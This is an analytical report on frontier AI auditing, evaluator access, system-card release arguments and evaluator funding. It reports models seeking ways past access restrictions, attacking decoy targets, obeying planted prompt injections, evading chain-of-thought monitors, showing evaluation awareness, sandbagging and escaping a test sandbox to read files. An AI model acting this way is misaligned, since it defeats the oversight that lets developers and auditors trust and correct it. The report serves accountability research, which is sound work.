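The last error is a *mismatch of security boundaries*, in which a company protects its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but stores its weights on poorly defended servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. This is a realistic worry because thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

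### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show which of these errors an auditor has ruled out. The estimates of readiness date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several versions of a model, with its chain of thought and with filters the auditor can switch off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
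| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box use of key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; safety cases; records of decisions | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; checking that the audited model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box use of all models; all training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; searches for undisclosed training | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
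| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident records; physical sites at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels describe how much the auditor had to take on trust, and above all whether the auditor could have caught a lie. A higher level does not mean a safer company, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can detect most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control treaty verification and is meant to work even against a well-funded company that cheats at every opportunity.

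The standard example of such cheating is Volkswagen, whose cars switched into a cleaner mode during laboratory tests, as *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* recounts. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed how to protect AI evaluations from this "Volkswagen problem". A company could, for example, give its auditors a model with stronger safeguards than the one customers use. An auditor at AAL-1 would probably miss this substitution, whereas an auditor at AAL-2 compares statistical signatures of the two models.

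Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They acknowledge that some other fields would not call such a brief engagement an audit.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by Illinois's audit law 0.2% of its revenue, so cost is a weak reason for large developers to refuse one. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. At the higher levels, auditors also lack ways to prove that they have seen everything. For example, one employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

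### What counts as "appropriate" access

The EU Code of Practice requires companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what access is appropriate in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap. It divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time, and then defines three access levels. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike the similarly named AALs, which describe how far to trust an auditor's conclusion.

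| Access level | Use of the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training, the chain of thought, and filters the evaluator can switch off | System prompt; risky topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; the company's statements about its own tests | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities of the model's output words | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | "The state of the art" |
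| AL3 | Adds full white-box access to the model's internal activity and its filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full test reports and transcripts | "More innovative" |

The last column is an interpretation, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. For instance, the Code entitles outsiders who monitor a released model to a version with the fewest safeguards. They infer that evaluators should get the same version before release, because the security risk is about equal. The inference is reasonable, but a company could dispute it. The Code also defines "best practice" partly by what developers accept among themselves, so if all companies gave evaluators little access, that would help keep the required minimum low.

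The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues use that figure for AL1 and AL2. Companies have often allowed much less time. In 2025, for example, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access helps because no one can try every possible prompt. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer samples to measure its performance. Researchers have found white-box methods the most useful for uncovering hidden behavior in openly available models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model. More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for too little of another. For example, an evaluator who has only a week can make little use of a large file of training records.

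Companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators could use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today.

All of this concerns access to models and documents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. Audits at AAL-2 and above include staff interviews, but no existing scheme has auditors check whether staff understand their own systems. This gap will matter more if AI systems do more of the work of building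 their successors.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its new model does not reach the threshold for novel biological weapons, such as Anthropic's CB-2, because it can't replace a world-leading specialist. No one can test this directly, since the test would be to develop the weapon. The company uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory protocols, and reasons from the scores. Its claim holds only if:

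- the tests measure the relevant ability;
- staff ran and scored them properly;
- no one could get much better answers from the model with more effort;
- the version tested is as capable as the one in use.

At AAL-1, an auditor could spend a few weeks putting private biology questions to several versions of the model with the filters off. If the answers were poor, the auditor could report finding no evidence of the ability in that time. The auditor would have to take the company's word for how it trained the model, whether its own tests went as described, and whether it had handed over the most capable version. A better-equipped team might also get better answers from the model.

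At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun some of the company's biology tests and read the full safety case. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives useful examples of what to look for. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and questions about lab work are informative only if they cover the steps where a real weapons project would get stuck. The auditor could also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and confirm that the company deployed the model it submitted. But the auditor would still assume that the tests it didn't check were as sound as the ones it did, and that the company had no secret training runs.

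AAL-3 would largely remove those assumptions. The auditor could search all the training data for dangerous biology, train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and use computing records to check for an undisclosed model. The auditor would still have to trust the monitoring equipment and the hardware. At AAL-4, several independent teams would check those too, and would have to assume little more than that well-studied cryptography is secure and that no one is cheating in an entirely new way.

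The higher levels mostly add certainty about the company's conduct. An AAL-4 auditor would know almost exactly which tests the company ran on which model, but could still be wrong about what the model would do for a skilled biologist using a method that no one has tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, and saying that a model "does not reach the threshold" asserts such a bound.

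An auditor can be far more confident in the narrower claim that the company set its threshold in advance, tested the right model competently, and got scores well below the threshold. If the scores are close to the threshold, the company can act before it is sure, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### The industry's case for a supporting role

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Outsiders can confirm the company's results, test its conclusions by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks, such as in biosecurity. But good assessors are scarce, assessment methods vary in quality, and results are hard to compare without common technical standards. The Forum therefore recommends that developers choose the timing and depth of outside assessments most likely to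 produce useful results, and give assessors only the information they need.

The two sides agree on much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes audits as a complement to internal work, and a weak outside test can do harm if it creates false confidence. They disagree about who decides what to examine. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But the company judges how far away the model is, and that judgment is among the main things an outsider should check. A company that chooses the questions can also unintentionally lead an honest assessor into portfolio blindness by offering its best-understood system. Brundage and his co-authors would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

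### Who has to prove what

Some of the harshest criticism of outside evaluation comes from people who think AI could cause human extinction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned of extinction but disagree about almost everything else, including how to make advanced AI safe. The essay argues that companies should therefore have to prove their research won't kill everyone before they continue it, whereas evaluators let them continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

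The essay adds that evaluation makes sense only if a law stops companies from deploying dangerous models, and that evaluation diverts money and talent from campaigns for such a law. Its author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. Insiders also told the author that they could not criticize the companies publicly for fear of losing access.

A law requiring audits may achieve little unless someone knows how to do them, and today's evaluators are developing the methods. An audit can also leave the burden of proof with the company. Under the EU Code, a company must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, and an auditor could look for flaws in that argument. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes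 a stricter scheme. If lack of access leaves even one stage of a system's development and use unrated, the whole system gets the lowest of four ratings, below the rating for a system that fails to meet basic industry expectations.

The objection is still strong against AAL-1. An auditor who reports finding no evidence of danger after three weeks has taken on the burden of proof and barely begun to meet it. At higher levels, the dispute is about whether development should continue at all. If tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, a company that had to prove safety beyond doubt might never succeed and would have to stop. The essay's author would welcome that result. Supporters of auditing mostly want to make continuing development safer, and better audits will not settle that disagreement.

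### State inspectors or private auditors

Governments could do this work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine auditing regimes to recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. It cites the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information, and the high cost of verifying companies' claims. All three reasons apply to the biological weapons example. A government laboratory can use classified knowledge to judge an answer that a private tester might not be allowed to see, and a state inspector doesn't depend on fees from the company.

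*Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors under public oversight. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to keep up with the technology. Private auditors would also spread power more widely, since governments already regulate AI and use it for national security. A nonprofit overseer would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

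The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found problems that developers fixed before release, so governments can evidently build the necessary skills, at least on a small scale. Private auditors can limit their conflicts of interest. Brundage and his co-authors would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. But they have not settled who would pay, and letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

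The two proposals overlap. *Public vs Private Bodies* would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests to private firms under public supervision, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects AAL-4 to need government involvement. They differ mainly over who should run the deep tests of models in the meantime. The case for state testing is stronger for biological and nuclear risks, because private auditors can't easily acquire classified knowledge. Private firms have more relevant experience in reviewing a company's decision records and interviewing its staff. A state inspector would also need extensive access to models and facilities. Without a legal right to that access, the inspector would depend on the company's invitation, as private evaluators do now.

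## How system cards argue for release

An outsider who can't test a model or inspect the company's records has to judge its release mainly from the system card. For a model in a high tier, the card describes a threat and a threshold, then the test results and safeguards the company uses to justify its decision. The company can publish measurements for some of these steps, but others depend on its judgment or on evidence it keeps private.

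In autumn 2026, OpenAI made arguments of this kind in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and Google in a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which the blogger Zvi quotes and reviews in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Cyberattacks, through misuse or the model's own misbehavior | Biological and chemical weapons of a new kind | High-impact cyberattacks |
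| Threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | CB-2: replaces scarce expert talent | Critical capability level: significantly helps attackers |
| Finding | Reached | Not reached | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching it |
| Main safeguards | Refusal training, monitoring, restricted access to advanced cyber functions | The same biological safeguards as on the earlier Fable 5.1 | Filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning, action against abusive accounts |
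| Main judgment | Whether the safeguards are strong enough | How much the model's weaknesses limit it | How close the model is, and whether the safeguards are strong enough |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published cards for newer models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

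### One chain in full

Anthropic lays out every step of its argument about novel biological weapons and gives numbers for some of them. The latest results are in the system card for Mythos 5.2, a model that only vetted organizations can use. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the key passages.

Anthropic considers rare expertise the main obstacle to building a novel weapon, so the question for CB-2 is whether the model can replace it. To find out, the company gave teams 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help, and graders assessed their reports. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Both are presumably safe substitutes for weapons work. The main results were:

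- Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Thirteen of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, and 14 of 16 on the other, said they couldn't have finished in time without it.
- No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts.
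- The model cited research of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but bad at judging novelty and identifying the technical details that mattered, and kept the model below CB-2.

The results partly support that conclusion. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so by the graders' estimate the teams worked more than seven times as fast as they could have alone. But a plan that scores 3 out of 10 for feasibility isn't much use to a weapon maker, even if it was produced quickly. The best report also came from specialists, which suggests that expertise still mattered. However, the teams had significant trouble with Anthropic's products and tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's abilities weren't necessarily the cause, so a better setup might have produced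 better reports.

Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher feasibility score would have put the model in the next tier. It isn't clear whether a 4 would have been enough or the company would have waited for an 8. Anthropic's executives have the final say on such assessments, so the company that wanted to sell the model also decided how to interpret a score with no stated cutoff.

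Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. CB-2 once described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic later changed this to a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under the older wording, the finding that expert teams did weeks of work in two days would count for more. The low feasibility scores might still have kept the model below the threshold, but it would have been much closer.

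### Arguing from an earlier model

Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the company's tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This comparison is reasonable when two models are alike, but the conclusion about Opus 5.5 can't be firmer than the one about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, had ruled out CB-2 only "with some uncertainty".

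A developer's conclusion about an earlier model can also change. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents during cyber tests had left it less certain. This made the July comparison less reassuring.

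Even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the newest may be far more capable than the one the company originally examined in depth. Zvi expects some future model to bring a sudden jump in weapons-related ability, and he is not convinced Anthropic's method would catch it in advance.

Automated AI research raises a similar problem. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi complained that Anthropic's tests in this area had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company was relying on impressions instead. The threshold does include a number, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic reported that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 showed no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

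That number makes the company's conclusion easier to dispute. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi argues that Anthropic therefore couldn't say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 fell below the threshold. METR's central estimate is just under 2, and it was for a different internal model, though one Zvi considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. Anthropic may well be right, but the range is too wide to justify much confidence.

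Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities, but still chose a wider safety margin for now. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified professionals broader access. Rerouting these tasks is a substantial precaution, but Anthropic hasn't tied it to a tier, so the company could stop doing it without reclassifying the model.

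### Releasing a model in the highest tier

OpenAI placed Astra in its highest cyber tier, so its case for release depended on its safeguards. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocks the creation of exploits, which are working attacks on those flaws.

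OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, and trained it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The company encrypts saved versions of the model and requires them to pass alignment tests before employees can use them. It reports results from many tests to show that Astra itself behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tests leave out the protections OpenAI adds in normal use.

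| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a second model that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks decoy targets outside an assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office tasks, such as a data leak (default settings) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

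These are large improvements, and OpenAI built some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass them. OpenAI also says that a score of zero doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use. But an improvement over Sol doesn't show that Astra is safe enough. Astra still looked for a way past restrictions in almost a fifth of runs on one test. The situations in that test were mostly low-stakes, and further safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempts. The acceptable rate of such attempts for a model with Critical hacking ability is a matter of judgment.

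The choice of measure can make a safeguard look stronger or weaker. In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds 0.21% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 3% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore explain part of the gap between the two companies' results, and harder attacks may explain the rest. Gray Swan's measure is more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who will keep trying after one failure.

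The final release decision has no numerical standard. OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model in a high tier once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In November, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its safety determinations. Readers can't tell from that wording whether the group reviewed a particular determination.

### How Google handles uncertainty

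Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In March 2025, by contrast, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and critics said it had broken public commitments (Fortune, 2025).

In its main finding about Argon, Google says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the company's critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons information, as well as a tracked level for evading human oversight. This wording is cautious but vague, since a model that Google can't rule out as "approaching" a level could be well below it or very close. Google was more specific about the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, stating that it had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas.

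Uncertainty on this scale is a good reason to add safeguards early, and Google did so. But the uncertainty also makes the claim hard to disprove. Zvi found many of the scores in the report impossible to interpret. Google wrote that the results of its red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, had "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers can learn little from this without knowing the thresholds. Zvi also accused the company of choosing different earlier models for different comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

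### A thinner card

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a narrower set of questions. xAI measures behavior related to malicious use and loss of control. It also tests the model's abilities in cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it sets out to describe its method and results.

Test results alone don't make an argument for release. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a table comparing what companies report, includes an entry that describes a set of cyber tests but lists "None" for the classification under a safety framework. Readers of such a card learn how the model scored, but not whether the company considers the score dangerous or what it would do about a higher one. The longer cards leave a lot to judgment, but they state a conclusion that someone can challenge.

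### How companies present unfavorable results

OpenAI says in the main points of Astra's card that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. This weakens one of OpenAI's safeguards, because its monitors read that reasoning. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from artificial tests like this, and that Astra breaks fewer security and safety restrictions than Sol overall. It says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating.

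The company deserves credit for putting this finding near the top of the card, but the finding also affects other evidence in the document. OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many signs of serious misbehavior as with Sol. It identified misbehavior by judging the model's chain of thought, so if Astra reveals less there, some of the drop could reflect misbehavior that the judges missed. Tests of what the model does, such as whether it attacks a decoy, are less open to this problem.

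On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added caveats to the card about its alignment tests, including that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. It later corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Dated corrections are good practice, but the card's first readers saw fewer caveats.

The monitoring problem grew in the next model. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested). OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger monitoring. But when it found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, it changed how readily the model refuses high-risk requests. Companies can often fix refusal problems before launch, but no one yet has a reliable fix for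 reasoning that hides what a model is doing.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly warns that the model might be harder to monitor. It cites as weak evidence that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning.

Anthropic also gave little weight to a score that pointed to a higher tier. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, scoring in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the test can't serve as a warning if Anthropic would be reassured by a low score and not alarmed by a high one.

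Announcements tend to leave out unfavorable results that appear in system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's main alignment test. The system card adds that, in one set of tests run without Anthropic's usual added safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Both statements can be true because the tests measure different things, but customers are more likely to read the announcement.

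### How outside evaluators appear in the cards

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself and says that outside testers' input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. The system cards present that input in several ways, and the company usually keeps some control over the wording.

Anthropic named two evaluators for Opus 5.5, METR and Frontier Design. METR wrote the first draft of its summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) published the summary on its own site with a note explaining this arrangement. METR also said it hadn't tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks to study how much the model might speed up AI research.

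Anthropic's executive summary says external testing produced findings "consistent with" the company's conclusion on AI research. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as confirmation that the model is below the threshold, which METR was careful not to claim.

OpenAI's card for Astra names Gray Swan and gives figures for its results. METR published its own report on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. The company may therefore still influence a separate report, although readers can at least see the conditions.

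During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, an unnamed partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident and rated it low severity. Without the partner's name or a separate account from it, readers have only Anthropic's description. Google also didn't name the outside testers of Gemini 3. A commenter on Zvi's blog pointed out that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out.

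### What companies leave out, and why

Companies leave both hazardous details and trade secrets out of their system cards, and the two can overlap. Zvi attributes the lack of detail about Argon's safeguards to trade secrets, but the same details might also help attackers. Outsiders who can't see the redacted text can't tell which reason explains a given omission.

An independent reader can help with this problem. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the public report to be updated to match it. But a system card written for a launch leaves much less time for such a review than a risk report does.

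System cards also contain little about models that only employees use, such as the internal model behind METR's November estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does discuss unreleased models.

Some of the reasoning also appears outside the card. For alignment risk, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 refers readers to the August risk report, which divides the company's argument into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. This structure makes it easier for a critic to find a weak point. The report rates several possible dangers in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is harder to work out how these ratings add up to an overall risk that Anthropic calls low.

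### Do the conclusions outrun the evidence?

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that these documents have become the way companies publicly account for their models, even when the evidence that mattered most to the release decision stays inside the company.

Companies have good reasons to rely on judgment. Tests saturate quickly, so last year's pass mark may be useless for this year's model. Experts who weigh many imperfect tests can also notice problems that a fixed formula would miss. Zvi, a close outside reader of these cards, has found the three leading labs' practical decisions reasonable so far. But he warns that relying on judgment works only in a company with a strong safety culture, and fails completely if the people in charge treat the assessment as a formality. Readers can't easily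 tell from a card which kind of company produced it.

The critics' claim is stronger when a company benefits from its own conclusion. OpenAI's statement that Astra reached the Critical tier needs little more proof, since the company would gain by placing the model lower. The evidence is weaker for claims that a model falls below a threshold or that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, because these conclusions favor the company and outsiders often can't see what would have changed them.

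Secrecy explains only part of this. Before its next test, Anthropic could state what feasibility score would lead it to treat a model as having reached CB-2. Stating the score wouldn't reveal anything about how to make a weapon. Anthropic could still use its judgment to depart from that score, but it would then have to explain why.

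## What counts and scores of many disclosures show

Reading a few system cards closely shows how particular companies argue, but not whether those cards are typical. Several research groups have coded many documents by fixed rules. Some counted who ran each evaluation or scored how much each report disclosed, and others graded whole companies. They found that companies run most of the evaluations in their own system cards and often leave out information readers need to check the results. The groups agree less on how the companies rank.

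### Who runs the evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, companies ran 68% themselves. Others ran at most 166, or about two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in the system cards of competing developers, and some get money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise describes a small field of specialists and a few government agencies. An evaluator that tests several companies' models can compare them, but if it overlooks a danger in one, it may overlook the same danger in all of them.

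The count gives a multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon the same weight as a two-week attempt to break a model's safeguards, so we can't tell from the 68% who did most of the work or whose results mattered most to the release. The count also includes only what companies disclose. They probably run many internal tests they never mention, and some outside work may stay confidential, so the true outside share could be lower or higher.

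A company should run most of its own tests, because it has to check early versions that no outsider sees. The small amount of outside testing is more worrying, because the paper found that its funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR refuses payment from frontier developers and donations from their employees.

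METR needs a lot of money because it competes with AI companies for staff, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. It seems able to raise that money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to its *Updates*. That would pay for more than 100 short audits at the prices Brundage and his co-authors estimated, though METR will also spend it on research and incident investigations.

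Apollo Research says it generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on its evaluation. Apollo has also relied on philanthropy, including a $2.2 million grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*.

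In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It announced that it had raised money from investors led by 50Y and was building products to monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserves some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put its mission first.

The change gives Apollo a source of income besides donors but creates a new conflict of interest. Apollo wants to sell its tools to leading companies that build or use AI agents, and it may also evaluate some of those companies' models. A fee that doesn't depend on an evaluation's result offers little protection if a harsh result could lose Apollo a product sale. The rules Apollo published two months earlier don't cover that situation.

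Other evaluators also have mixed funding. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, receives grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *Our funding* lists paid work for OpenAI, including development of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind.

AI companies also fund outside research together. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a fund that aims, among other things, to enable independent evaluations. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, which also support METR, contribute to the fund. The Forum took over managing it after the original manager announced its own closure in June 2025.

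A few funders can strongly influence which dangers get studied, and if one changes its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once. Concentrated funding doesn't prove that evaluators are biased, though, because a foundation that supports several of them may have no stake in any AI company.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. Evaluators would then depend less on the company they are assessing. But the industry would still be paying for its own scrutiny, so the plan would work only if someone other than the companies controlled the money.

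### Where outsiders do more of the work

Outside evaluators contribute much more than developers to research on AI's social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared how 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside evaluation sources covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more broadly and rigorously.

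Access probably explains much of the contrast with system cards. Anyone who can use a released model can test it for bias, but outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model for weapons knowledge.

Even on social impacts, only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, who moderated content, what the work cost and what infrastructure it used. The researchers interviewed developers to learn why so little of this reaches the public, and found that companies gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with product adoption or legal compliance. This finding, which document counts alone couldn't have shown, suggests that legal requirements would produce more information than appeals to openness. California's SB 53 won't supply much of this information on social impacts, because it concerns catastrophic risk.

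The comparison somewhat favors outside researchers. A developer's report has to cover a whole model at launch, whereas a researcher who writes a paper about bias has chosen that topic and will naturally cover it in more depth. This difference in scope means the gap in rigor reflects less badly on developers than it seems to, but it doesn't explain why their reporting got worse over time.

### What evaluation reports leave out

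Readers also need to know how evaluators worked before they rely on their conclusions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports that developers and outside groups wrote about frontier systems between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for an omitted item, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86.

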